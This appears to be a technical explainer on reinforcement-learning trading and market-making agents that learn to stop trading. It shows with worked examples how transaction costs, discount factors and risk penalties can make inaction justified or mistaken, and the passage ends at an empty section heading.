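# Reinforcement learning agents that learn not to trade: costs, risk penalties and inaction

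## What the agents do, what they pay, and what counts as doing nothing

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Researchers have trained such agents to trade shares and currencies, post prices on exchanges and bid in auctions. Some of these agents learn not to trade, even though they were trained to make money.

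In *JaxMARL-HFT*, Mohl, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a year of order data for Amazon's shares, about 400 million orders. The agents were market makers, traders who post prices to buy and to sell and hope to earn the gap between them. The value of their portfolios rose towards zero during training because they learned to trade very rarely. They still lost about 0.2 ticks on average, a tick being the smallest price step an exchange allows. The researchers write that with rewards of this kind, an optimal policy "seems to be to never trade".

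Much simpler agents do the same. QuantJourney's *Reinforcement Learning for Trading, from Scratch*, a practitioner's tutorial, describes ten agents trained on Bitcoin prices with a cost of 2 basis points (bp), or 0.02%, per trade. In seven weeks of test data, nine of them made no trades. The tenth traded 680 times and lost 5.7%.

An agent that has stopped trading may have learned correctly that no available trade covers its cost, or its training may have gone wrong. *Zero Collapse* (2026) documents training runs in simulated auctions where reward improved, then dropped to nearly zero and stayed there.

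### One trading agent, step by step

At each step, QuantJourney's agent observes a state made up of the price's distance from its recent average, sorted into nine bands, and the position the agent already holds. It then takes one of three actions: long, which gains when the price rises; short, which gains when the price falls; or flat, which means holding only cash. The nine bands and three positions make 27 states. A policy is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action.

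In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) states the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected sum of rewards from that state onwards. Trading agents usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below one, for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size.

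The reward itself is the return on the position minus the cost of changing it. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, write it with a third term for risk:

Rₜ = hₜ rₜ₊₁ − c |hₜ − hₜ₋₁| − λhₜ²

Here h is the position (+1, 0 or −1), r the return over the next step, c the one-way cost per unit traded and λ the risk penalty. The agent chooses h before it sees r, so the choice depends on the expected return, μ. Other designs vary the details. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* (2023), for instance, uses logarithmic returns and lets the user set the strength of the risk term, where zero means the trader is indifferent to risk.

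Suppose that c is 2 bp and λ is 1 bp, and that the agent starts flat. It goes long, stays long, and then turns short:

| Step | Position | Next return | Gain on position | Trading cost | Risk penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +5 bp | +5 | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | +1 | −3 bp | −3 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | −1 | −6 bp | +6 | −4 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | | | +8 | −6 | −3 | −1 |

The agent got the direction right in two of the three steps and made 8 bp before charges, but finished 1 bp down after trading costs and the risk penalty. An agent that stayed flat would have finished at zero. Switching from long to short was the most expensive move because it meant trading two units. The agent is still short, and closing that position would cost another 2 bp. Even without the risk penalty, the three rewards add up to only +2 bp, so closing the position would leave no profit.

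### How the agent learns

Q-learning works by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each step the agent compares this estimate with what it has just received plus the best estimate for the next state, s′, and moves part of the way towards the new figure:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

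With a learning rate α of 0.1 and all estimates at zero, a first reward of +2 bp raises the estimate to 0.2 bp. The agent sometimes acts at random so that it also tries actions that look poor. QuantJourney's agents start by choosing every action at random and end by choosing 5% of them that way. When a table of states would be too large, a neural network produces the estimates instead, and the method is called deep Q-learning. Every estimate assumes some set of later decisions, called the continuation, and whether a trade looks good can depend on which continuation is assumed.

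Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. The agent runs its current policy for a while, then calculates each action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected from that state. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of actions with a negative one. In actor-critic versions, one network (the actor) chooses the actions and another (the critic) estimates the expected outcome. Felizardo, Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems*, explain that the critic is there to reduce the high variance of the updates, which would otherwise swing with lucky or unlucky runs of returns.

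Mohl and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. PPO is less dominant in the wider market-making literature, where *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) counts six works with deep Q-learning or its "double" variant and two with PPO, still more than with any other policy-gradient method. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), designed PPO to learn several times from the same batch of experience without ruining the policy. It divides an action's new probability by its old one and stops crediting improvements once the ratio leaves a band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. An action with a probability of 10% and a positive advantage therefore earns no further credit for rising above 12% in that update. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with a random policy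 scored at 0 and the best result at 1, this clipping averaged 0.82, against −0.39 for the same method with no restraint on policy changes. Clipping removes the incentive to move further outside the band, but the probability can still overshoot, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes.

PPO can also include an entropy bonus, a training term that rewards the policy for choosing more randomly. With three actions, entropy peaks at about 1.10 when all are equally likely and falls to about 0.11 when one has a probability of 98% and the others 1% each. The bonus makes the policy less likely to settle on a single action early. Zeng and colleagues set it to zero in their main simulations, which ran for 61,440 steps in batches of 2,048, or thirty updates.

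### The market maker's task

A market maker hopes to collect the cost that the trader in the worked example pays on every trade. Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, a record of standing offers to trade at stated prices. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) sets out the usual terms. The best bid is the highest price a buyer is offering, the best ask is the lowest price a seller is offering, the spread is the gap between them, and the mid-price is the point halfway. A fill occurs when someone else's trade executes a posted order. The market maker's inventory is its purchases minus its sales, and it may be negative.

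*Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner, Savani and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the best bid is 100.00 and the best ask is 100.50, so the mid-price is 100.25. A market maker who bids 99.50 and asks 101.00, for 100 units each, earns 150 if both orders fill, but often only one does. Suppose the market maker bids 100.00 instead and buys 100 units. Measured against the mid-price, it gains 0.25 per unit, or 25 in total. If the mid-price then drops by 0.50, the inventory loses 50, and the market maker is down 25 without having sold anything.

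A market-making agent's reward is the gain on each fill relative to the mid-price, plus the inventory times the change in the mid-price. Designers commonly subtract an inventory penalty, often νh², where h now stands for the inventory. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) uses a quadratic penalty like this. Cheridito and Weiss used a penalty proportional to the size of the inventory and found that it made profits steadier but smaller.

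### Four ways of doing nothing

An agent can do nothing by staying flat or by leaving an existing position unchanged. A market maker can also post no quotes, or post them so far from the mid-price that nobody trades against them. Any policy that almost never trades or gets a fill counts as inactive, but the consequences depend on which of these it relies on.

Staying flat and keeping the current position are the same only when the agent has no position. Felizardo and colleagues note that some designers let the agent choose among positions (long, neutral, short) and others among trades (buy, sell, hold). The natural "do nothing" action is to go flat when the agent chooses positions, and to hold when it chooses trades. The same action number can mean either one. Action 0 means flat in QuantJourney's program, but in *Capturing Financial markets to apply Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) it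 means "Hold", which carries over the previous position. If an agent is long one unit and pays 2 bp to trade, going flat means selling at that cost and leaving the market, while holding costs nothing but keeps the agent exposed to every later return. An agent stuck on going flat ends up in cash, but one stuck on holding may indefinitely keep a position it opened more or less by chance. Both have almost no turnover, so turnover alone can't distinguish them.

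A market maker that quotes far enough from the market price trades almost as little as one that doesn't quote at all. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, gave their agents the option not to quote and represented it as quoting at an infinite distance from the market price. In their model, the rate of fills on each side is A·exp(−kδ), where δ is the distance of the quote. With their baseline values (A = 140, k = 1.5), a quote 1 away from a price of about 100 would get about 31 fills per trading session, and a quote 3 away would get fewer than two. At a distance of 10, well outside the range open to their agents, the formula gives roughly one fill in 23,000 sessions.

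An agent can therefore withdraw from the market by quoting wide, even if it has no "do not quote" action. Spooner and colleagues' agent must always quote unless it has reached its inventory limit, but it may quote wide. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* restricts this by leaving out the action that widens both quotes at once. Wang and colleagues cite minimum quoting times set by exchanges. A registered market maker in London must keep quotes posted for 90% or more of the London Stock Exchange's continuous trading in the mandatory period, while on Deutsche Börse the minimum is half of daily trading hours, averaged over a month.

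Staying flat also differs from holding a position because its reward is certain. When h stays at zero, all three terms of the reward are zero at every step, whatever the price does, so the agent can learn this reward from a single step. By contrast, if a long position truly earns an average of 1 bp per step after costs, with random swings that have a standard deviation of 20 bp, the agent would need about 1,600 independent steps before the average stood two standard errors above zero. A market maker that stops quoting gets the same certain zero only if it holds no inventory, since price changes would otherwise still affect its reward.

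Whether doing nothing earns a reward of zero depends on how the reward is designed. *High-Dimensional Stock Portfolio Trading with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets the reward for holding cash to the average next return of the whole set of assets, so it can be positive or negative.

### Justified and false inaction

Inaction is justified if no policy available to the agent would earn more after costs and penalties, and false otherwise. An available policy uses only the information the agent receives and the actions its designer allows, and it faces the same costs and penalties. An agent therefore makes no mistake by not trading on a profitable signal it cannot observe. Any good policy also includes some inaction, because costs create a no-trade region, a set of signals and positions for which the best choice is to leave the position unchanged.

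Zeng and colleagues argue that return and turnover, the figures that studies of trading agents commonly report, cannot show whether an inactive agent is right not to trade. An agent that never holds a position earns zero whether or not the market offers opportunities. They therefore built a simulated market in which they could compute a near-exact optimal policy for comparison. They count a state as falsely inactive if the optimal policy would gain by trading there but the learned policy keeps its position with a probability above 90%. Of 50 PPO agents that could observe the signal fully and differed only in their random seed, 11 missed more than a tenth of the available advantage through false inactivity. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoffs are conventions, but the result suggests that an agent that stops trading has not necessarily judged its market correctly.

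QuantJourney considers its nine idle Bitcoin agents justified in not trading, and a test on artificial prices gives this view some support. The same learner, given prices designed to return to their average, was in the market 22.6% of the time and returned 32.5% on data it had not seen. It can evidently learn to trade when the pattern is strong. It is less clear whether it would find a faint pattern, and ten runs of one learner do not cover all the policies possible with 27 states.

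The inaction in Mohl and colleagues' experiments is harder to judge. Their agent did markedly worse when it had to submit orders at every step than when it could abstain. That comparison favours abstaining over constant quoting, but it does not rule out a good policy that quotes selectively. Mohl and colleagues also suspect that their simulator makes profit difficult, because it cancels the agent's earlier orders at each step and the agent loses its place in the queue. If they are right, inaction that is justified in the simulator could be a mistake on an exchange where orders keep their place.

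## When transaction costs make not trading the right policy

Economists worked out when an investor should leave a portfolio alone long before anyone trained an agent to trade. They started from Robert Merton's model, published around 1970, in which an investor divides wealth between a safe asset and a risky one and trades for free. The investor maximises expected utility, which counts each extra dollar for a little less than the one before, so risk lowers it. If market conditions stay constant, the investor should keep a fixed fraction of wealth in the risky asset, say 60%, by selling a little whenever its price rises and buying a little whenever it falls. Guasoni and Muhle-Karbe point out in *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs* (2012) that this implies infinite trading volume over any period, however short, because prices never stop moving.

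### The no-trade region

In 1976 Magill and Constantinides added a proportional cost, which is a fixed fraction of the amount traded. They concluded that the investor should trade only enough to keep the risky fraction within a range around the ideal. *Asymptotics and Duality for the Davis and Norman Problem* (2010) describes their derivation as somewhat heuristic, and credits Davis and Norman with making it rigorous in 1990 and showing how to compute the edges of the range. If the ideal is 60%, the range might run from 50% to 70%. At 65% the investor does nothing. At 71% the investor sells just enough to return to 70%, rather than to 60%.

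The range exists because moving one more dollar gains almost nothing when the portfolio is already close to the ideal, but still costs the full fee. The harm from being away from the ideal grows with the square of the distance, so being ten percentage points away does about a hundred times as much harm as being one point away. Suppose selling a dollar of shares brings in 99 cents. The investor should sell only if a dollar of shares is worth less to them than 99 cents of cash, buy only if it is worth more than a dollar of cash, and do neither if its value is in between.

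The same reasoning gives the width w of the range. A wider range lets the portfolio drift further, which does harm in proportion to w². But the portfolio also hits the edges less often, so the total spent on trading is lower, roughly in proportion to c/w. The sum of the two, Aw² + Bc/w for some constants A and B, is smallest when w³ = Bc/(2A), so the width grows with the cube root of the trading cost c. Guasoni and Muhle-Karbe trace this result to Shreve and Soner (1994) and Rogers (2004), who also found that the investor's overall loss grows with the cost to the power of two thirds. If the cost rises eightfold, the width doubles and the loss quadruples.

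Because of the cube root, even cheap trading leaves a wide range of inaction. Cutting the cost from 1% to 0.1% leaves the range nearly half as wide as before. Constantinides found in 1986 that a wide range does the investor little harm, because small departures from the ideal hardly matter. *Portfolio Optimization under Transaction Costs with Recursive Preferences* (2024) confirms the cube root for a broader class of investors and finds that costs also shift the whole range towards smaller risky positions, though this effect is smaller.

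An agent that starts with no position will never trade if a position of zero lies inside the no-trade region for every signal it receives. That is unlikely in Merton's model when costs are small, because the risky asset's expected return is constant and the investor can recover the cost of buying over many years. Trading agents usually act on signals that fade, so they have much less time to recover that cost.

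### How long the signal lasts

Suppose a signal predicts a return of μ = 1 bp over the next step, and the prediction shrinks to a fraction ρ = 0.9 of its value each step. The expected returns are then 1 bp, 0.9 bp, 0.81 bp and so on, which add up to μ/(1 − ρ) = 10 bp if the agent keeps holding the position. Buying and later selling one unit costs 2c, so the trade beats never trading as long as c is below about 5 bp. The limit is slightly lower in practice, because an agent that sells after 20 steps has collected only 8.8 bp. The limit rises to 10 bp if the agent never has to sell, although a risk penalty would substantially reduce the reward for holding on.

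At c = 2 bp the round trip earns about 6 bp, but an agent that compared only the next step's 1 bp return with the 2 bp cost of buying would reject it. *Optimal multi-asset trading with linear costs* (2019) likewise explains that a trader can accept a loss on the first step because the signal will probably last long enough to recover it. The next step's return has to cover the cost by itself only when the signal has no persistence.

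The discount factor γ can make an agent short-sighted in just this way. It shrinks each later return, so the value of the trade before costs becomes μ/(1 − γρ):

| Discount factor γ | Value before costs | Value after paying 2 bp to buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 bp | +8.0 bp |
| 0.99 | 9.2 bp | +7.2 bp |
| 0.9 | 5.3 bp | +3.3 bp |
| 0.5 | 1.8 bp | −0.2 bp |
| 0 | 1.0 bp | −1.0 bp |

With γ = 0.5, the agent refuses the trade even before the cost of selling is counted. Refusing is the best policy for the objective it was given, so its learning may have worked perfectly. Judged by money earned, though, this is false inaction. Longer training would only reinforce it, so the designer has to raise γ.

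In *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading*, Théate and Ernst (2020) tuned an agent that makes one decision a day about a single stock. They found that a low discount factor made it less inclined to change its position, because the trading cost is immediate and the benefit comes later. An intermediate value worked best, which they attributed to the uncertainty of distant returns. But raising the discount factor does not necessarily increase trading, because a far-sighted agent also considers the cost of reversing the trade.

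### The value of waiting

Comparing the cost with the sum of future returns is better than looking one step ahead, but still isn't optimal. De Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs*, call this rule naive. They studied a trader who receives a persistent signal, pays a proportional cost, and may hold at most a fixed number of units long or short. The naive rule makes money on average, but it assumes that the trader buys now and makes no further decisions. A real trader could wait for a stronger signal, or might have to sell again when the signal turns.

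The best policy in their model uses a threshold. The trader goes fully long when the signal rises above it, fully short when the signal falls below its negative, and otherwise keeps the existing position. The right threshold depends on when a trader who is short gains by buying one unit now instead of waiting. If the signal next crosses the upper threshold, the trader would have bought anyway, so buying early costs nothing extra and earns the returns in between. If it crosses the lower threshold first, the trader must sell the unit again and has wasted 2c. With c = 2 bp and a 30% chance of crossing the lower threshold first, the expected waste is 1.2 bp. Buying now is worthwhile only if the returns expected before either crossing exceed that amount.

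For ρ = 0.9 and c = 2 bp, the trader acts on any signal above 0.2 bp under the naive rule and above 2 bp under the one-step rule. De Lataillade and colleagues prove that the best threshold is never higher than the one-step threshold, and they argue that it is generally higher than the naive one. The trader may therefore do better to wait when the signal is 0.3 bp, even though the expected total gain is 3 bp and the cost is 2 bp.

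Their model also makes it hard to distinguish trading rarely from never trading. They assume that the signal has no upper limit, so it will eventually cross any threshold, and the best policy always trades at some point. But if costs are high enough to put the threshold four standard deviations from zero, a normally distributed signal lies beyond it on only about one step in 16,000. A training run of 61,440 steps, the length Zeng and colleagues used, would contain about four such steps. In most tests, an agent that had learned the best policy would look the same as one that had learned nothing.

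Waiting can be the right choice even when the agent must always hold a position. Ma and Smith (2025), in *On the Effect of Alpha Decay and Transaction Costs*, modelled a trader who is always either long or short, pays a fee to switch, and receives signals that each predict two periods of returns. Suppose the newest signal points strongly upwards while the previous one points down even more strongly. The combined forecast for this period may favour going short, but only the newer signal will still apply next period. A trader who is long and switches to short would therefore probably have to switch straight back. The best policy requires stronger evidence for going short than a rule based only on the current period does.

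In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Continuous Intraday Market Bidding*, Boukas, Ernst and colleagues (2020) used real electricity-market data to test waiting. They trained an agent to run a simulated 200 MWh pumped-hydro plant, which stores energy by pumping water uphill and profits by buying power for cheap quarter-hours and selling it for expensive ones. Every 15 minutes from 17:00 to 03:00, the agent chose either "Trade" or "Idle", which accepted no orders. "Trade" accepted the combination of standing orders that earned the most immediately, provided the plant could still meet all its delivery commitments.

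Choosing "Idle" can mean giving up a certain profit, but it is worthwhile when better orders are likely to arrive later, because trading now commits storage the agent might need for those orders. Boukas and colleagues compared the agent with the industry's standard method, which amounts to choosing "Trade" every time. Over 110 test days from the German market, the agent earned 1.5% more on an average day and €15,681 more in total. Its daily profit ranged from 0.73% below the standard method's to 6.56% above it.

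Because the two policies differ only in when they idle, comparing them isolates the value of waiting quite well. That value was small on new data, and lower than the 2.6% advantage on the training days. The test also assumed that other traders would not react to the agent, which is generous in a market with few orders. Unprofitable trades cannot explain why the agent idled, because it could always have traded without an immediate loss.

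### Fixed and quadratic costs

A fixed cost is a flat fee per trade, whatever the size. Like a proportional cost, it creates a no-trade region, but the investor trades differently at the edge. Under a proportional cost, the investor makes many tiny trades there, each just large enough to stay inside the region. Under a flat fee, making many tiny trades would be ruinous. A larger trade incurs the same fee, so when the investor does trade, it makes sense to go all the way to the ideal position, which leads to rare, large trades.

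A flat $1 fee is 1% of a $100 trade but 0.01% of a $10,000 trade, so an agent limited to small positions may be right never to trade on a signal that would be profitable at a larger size. Tse and Zheng (2021), in *Speculative Trading, Prospect Theory and Transaction Costs*, found that a trader facing both a proportional cost and a fixed entry fee might do best to buy and hold or not to trade at all, depending on the market and the trader's preferences. Because their trader takes extra risks to avoid losses, the exact conditions do not carry over to an agent that simply maximises profit.

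Quadratic costs grow with the square of the trade and represent price impact, the tendency of large orders to push the price against the trader. Halving a trade halves its gain but cuts its cost to a quarter, so a small enough trade is always worth making. If a position gains 1 bp per unit and a trade of size x costs 10x² bp, the best trade is 0.05 units, which gains 0.05 bp and costs 0.025 bp. If the cost were instead proportional, at 2 bp per unit, no trade of any size would be profitable.

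Brini and Tantari (2021) give the exact solution for a market with quadratic costs and a fading signal. At every step the agent moves a fixed fraction k of the way from its current position towards a target:

hₜ = (1 − k) hₜ₋₁ + k × targetₜ

With k = 0.2 and a constant target, about 11% of the original gap remains after ten steps. Higher costs lower k and greater risk aversion raises it, but k never reaches zero, so higher costs slow the agent's trading without stopping it. If an agent faces purely quadratic costs, can trade in any size and has a useful signal, never trading must be a mistake. This conclusion fails for the many trading agents that can choose only among −1, 0 and +1. Their smallest trade is one whole unit, which costs 10 bp in the example above, so the no-trade region returns.

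Real markets combine these costs. De Lataillade and colleagues put fees on liquid markets at roughly 0.1 to 1 bp of the amount traded, plus a few basis points for the spread. They estimate that an order equal to 1% of a day's turnover, in an asset that typically moves 2% a day, costs about 20 bp in price impact. For much smaller orders, proportional costs can be larger than price impact, and most experiments with trading agents include only proportional costs. *Optimal Trading with Linear and (small) Non-Linear Costs* (2015) covers both. Far from the no-trade band, the trader moves toward the ideal position at a speed proportional to the distance from it, just as with quadratic costs alone.

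### Agents trained at different cost levels

If agents learn anything like these policies, they should trade less when trading costs more. Théate and Ernst gave an early demonstration in 2020 with an agent that used a form of deep Q-learning and could only be fully long or fully short, never in cash. They trained it on Apple shares at three cost levels, changing only the cost. As the cost rose, the agent changed position less often, and at high enough costs it stopped altogether, keeping either a long position ("buy and hold") or a short one ("sell and hold").

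An agent that stops trading in this way is still fully exposed to the market. With $100,000 at the start of the 2018–2019 test period, buying and holding Apple shares gained about $80,000, while selling them short and holding lost about $80,000, so the effect of stopping depended on which position the agent kept.

The agent sometimes became passive at ordinary costs too. Théate and Ernst charged 0.1% per trade in their main tests on 30 stocks and index funds, and reported the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by the standard deviation of returns. On funds tracking the Dow Jones, the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ 100, the agent's ratio matched that of buy and hold to three decimal places, as it would if the agent had bought once and held. They see this as the agent learning to be passive when active trading is too uncertain. They may well be right, but prices mostly rose during the test,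 which favored any agent that stayed long. They also had no optimal policy to compare the agent with, so the results show that it responded to costs in the right direction, but not whether it cut its trading by the right amount.

In *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026) trained an agent to offset the gains and losses from an option it has sold. An option is a contract whose value depends on the price of another asset. The agent can trade that asset, which offsets the effect of changes in the asset's price (delta), and a second option, which also offsets the effect of changes in volatility (vega). Its objective was to maximize average profit minus the variance of profit. They trained it with PPO on 40,000 simulated 60-day episodes and tested it on 10,000 more, averaging the results over four training runs. The benchmark recalculates the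 ideal hedge at every step and ignores costs.

In the table, turnover is the total change in position over an episode, per option sold:

| Cost of trading the asset / the option | Agent's asset turnover | Agent's option turnover | Agent's score | Benchmark's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bp / 1% | 3.07 | 2.33 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| 1 bp / 5% | 2.91 | 2.35 | −0.51 | −0.87 |
| 5 bp / 5% | 2.41 | 2.35 | −0.56 | −1.07 |

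The benchmark's turnover was 4.27 in the asset and 4.22 in the option in every setting, so the agent always traded less. In one test episode at the lowest costs, it left its option position almost unchanged for several stretches, much as an investor inside a no-trade region would. Trading less clearly helped in the two settings with higher costs. At the lowest costs, the agent scored slightly worse than the benchmark, but this does not necessarily mean that it traded too little. The benchmark uses the simulator's hidden volatility, which the agent cannot observe, so it is not an available policy in the sense used here.

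Asset turnover fell by 17% when the cost of trading the asset rose fivefold, but option turnover did not fall when the cost of trading the option rose by the same factor. Colombi and colleagues suggest that something besides cost governs the option trades. When they raised risk aversion from a low level, the agent first hedged more with the asset, which is about five times cheaper per unit even in the cheapest setting, and traded the option less. It started trading the option more only as risk aversion rose further. In the first two cost settings, option turnover was lowest at exactly the level of risk aversion used in the table, so the agent may already have been trading the option about as little as a reasonable hedge allowed.

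A hedging agent also has less to gain from not trading than a speculative one, because the option it has sold keeps it exposed whether or not it trades. Colombi and colleagues tested a simpler strategy that hedges only with the asset and trades no options. It avoided all the option costs but scored between −3.00 and −3.41, far below the agent's score in every setting.

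## How penalties on risk and volatility shrink positions to zero

Many trading agents face both a transaction cost and a risk penalty. When such an agent ends up in cash, the risk penalty may only have made the position smaller, and the transaction cost may have reduced it to zero. Whether the penalty alone can reduce a position to zero depends on how it behaves for positions near zero and on which position sizes the agent can choose.

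### The best position for one step

Suppose the agent starts flat, expects a positive return μ over the next step, and chooses the position h that maximises

μh − λσ²h² − c|h|

Here σ is the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the return. This is the reward from the first worked example, except that the risk penalty now grows with the variance σ². Going short would lose money on average, so only positive positions matter. For these, a small increase in h adds μ − c − 2λσ²h. If μ is below c, even the smallest purchase loses money. Otherwise the agent should buy until the increase adds nothing, which gives

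h* = max(0, μ − c) / (2λσ²)

A position of exactly zero results entirely from the trading cost. A position of 0.01 units incurs a hundredth of the cost of a full unit but only a ten-thousandth of the risk charge, so the risk charge hardly matters for very small positions. Doubling λ, the weight on the risk charge, halves the position, but no finite λ reduces it to zero.

This changes if the agent can hold only zero or one unit. Holding one unit earns μ − c − λσ², so the agent trades only if μ exceeds c + λσ². The risk penalty now raises the threshold just as a cost would.

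With μ = 5 bp, c = 2 bp and σ = 1%, the variance is 0.0001, or 1 bp, and the two agents behave as follows:

| λ | Position with any size allowed | Expected reward | Expected reward for one full unit | All-or-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 bp | +2 bp | Holds one unit |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.13 bp | +1 bp | Holds one unit |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.45 bp | −2 bp | Stays flat |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.23 bp | −7 bp | Stays flat |

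At λ = 5, the first agent holds 0.3 units and the second holds nothing, although they face the same market and the same reward. An agent will trade only if its smallest nonzero position is less than twice h*. At λ = 5, an agent that could buy half a unit would do so, for an expected reward of 0.25 bp. The all-or-nothing agent is right not to trade, since no position available to it has a positive expected reward, but a designer could get it to trade by allowing smaller positions.

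Monaco, Riva and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Risk-Aversion and Size-dependent fees in FX Trading with Fitted Natural Actor-Critic*, argue that risk aversion makes sense in trading only when the agent can choose intermediate positions. An agent that can hold only a full position or none can reduce its risk only by leaving the market.

Trained agents can learn policies of this shape. In *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization* (2020), agents facing a proportional cost and a quadratic risk penalty learned the main features of the optimal policy. They typically learned to follow the signal and avoid costs first, then refined their position sizes to control risk. Replacing the quadratic penalty with a hard position limit made learning harder, partly because the optimal policy then jumps at the edge of the no-trade region, and some agents' training diverged.

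### Estimating variance from profits

A designer can calculate the risk charge from a forecast of the portfolio's variance, as *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (2025) does alongside a penalty on turnover. Ritter (2017), in *Machine Learning for Trading*, avoids the forecast by using the agent's own profits:

R = δw − (κ/2)(δw)²

δw is the change in wealth over the step, after costs, and κ sets the strength of risk aversion. Ritter starts from an investor who wants high expected final wealth and low variance. If the changes in wealth are independent, the variance of their total is the sum of their variances, so the penalty can be applied separately at each step.

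Strictly, the penalty should apply to the squared difference between the profit and its average. That average depends on the policy, which the agent has not yet learned, so Ritter initially sets it to zero. This causes little error unless the strategy has a very high Sharpe ratio. For one unit in the example above, the squared mean is 25 squared basis points and the variance is 10,000, so Ritter's reward has almost the same optimum as the formula above, with κ = 2λ.

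The squared term penalises large gains as well as losses. At κ = 10, the reward peaks at a gain of 10% in one step and turns negative above 20%. Few positions with a daily volatility of 1% would ever gain that much in one step, but the effect can matter when rewards are large and rare. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents crossing a grid to reach a reward of 35. At intermediate risk aversion, they waited one move away from the reward for a couple of moves before taking it, probably because random delays made the arrival time uncertain and the penalty applied to deviations from the reward expected at each step.

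Ritter's own agent traded actively after ten million steps of Q-learning in a simulated market where the price tends to return to $50. At $45, buying 100 shares has an expected gain of more than $60 over the next step, while trading costs are $20 and the risk penalty is about $10. Ritter reports that setting κ to zero gave a much lower Sharpe ratio, so here the penalty improved trading without stopping it. The simulated signal was far stronger than most real ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading* (2021) also used a quadratic penalty, but on real currency prices, and its agent returned 9.3% after costs over a seven-year test.

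### Penalties that create a zero of their own

A penalty on the standard deviation can keep the agent flat even if trading is free. The standard deviation of a position's return is σ|h|, which has the same kink at zero as the trading cost. If the penalty has weight k, the expected reward from a long position is (μ − c − kσ)h. The agent should stay flat whenever μ is below c + kσ, whatever position sizes are available. Above that threshold, it should take the largest position it can, because the reward rises in proportion to h.

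In the example, σ is 100 bp and the return after costs is 3 bp, so any k above 0.03 keeps the agent flat. This limit on k depends on the period over which the designer measures risk. Expected returns grow in proportion to time, but the standard deviation of independent returns grows with its square root. If the 5 bp daily return lasted for 250 trading days and the agent bought only once, the limit would rise to about 0.79. A weight that seems mild for yearly returns can therefore prevent all trading when the designer applies it to daily ones.

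Tail-risk objectives have the same kink. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For one unit in the example, with normally distributed returns, the average of the worst 90% of outcomes is about −16 bp, while holding no position gives zero. Even the average of the worst 99% is only +0.3 bp. An agent that seems only slightly risk-averse may therefore refuse a trade that is profitable on average.

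Drawdown, the fall in a portfolio's value from its earlier peak, is also zero for a flat agent. Over a single day, one unit in the example has an expected drawdown of about 38 bp. *HARLF* (2025) subtracts both maximum drawdown and standard deviation from the return, with weights between 0.5 and 2. With a one-day reward, even at the lowest weights, the penalties would subtract about 69 bp from the unit's expected gain of 3 bp. However, the *HARLF* agent must spread all its money across the available assets, so unless one of them is cash, the penalties can only push it towards less volatile assets.

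These penalties don't rule out trading when expected returns are high enough. In *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, Gelissen and Yuan (2026) penalized their agents for CVaR at every step and gave them a cash account. Their selected group of ten policies still grew a portfolio of shares and gold by 34% a year over 22 months. Adding simulated data to the historical training data cut turnover by 41.5% with similar growth, so turnover can fall for reasons other than the risk penalty.

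### Ratios when nothing varies

Other designers use the Sharpe ratio as the reward. The average and standard deviation of a flat agent's returns are both zero, so its ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Programs usually avoid the error by adding a tiny number such as 10⁻⁸ to the denominator, or by setting the ratio to zero whenever the standard deviation is zero, and both methods give the flat agent a score of zero.

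A zero position is then best only if every alternative has a negative ratio, meaning it loses money on average after costs. The all-or-nothing agent in the example would trade under this reward, because 3 bp divided by 100 bp is positive. Apart from the effect of the tiny number in the denominator, the ratio stays the same when the agent doubles its position, so the agent has no reason to prefer small positions.

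Interest on cash can inflate the flat agent's score. If cash earns a steady 1 bp per day and the program divides the average return by a standard deviation of zero plus 10⁻⁸, the flat agent scores 10,000, far more than any real strategy could. Subtracting the interest rate from all returns first makes the score zero again.

The differential Sharpe ratio gives the agent a reward at every step for its effect on a running Sharpe ratio. Monaco and colleagues credit its early use in currency trading to Moody and Saffell, in 2001. If A is the running average of returns and B the running average of squared returns, a new return R earns

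D = [B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

A flat step has R = 0, which makes D approximately −½A/√B, or minus half the recent Sharpe ratio. Going flat therefore earns a negative reward for an agent that has been making money and a positive reward for one that has been losing it. The reward fades if the agent stays flat, because A and B both shrink towards zero. The denominator of D also shrinks, so the first trade after a long flat spell can produce a very large reward or penalty.

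### Experiments that raise risk aversion

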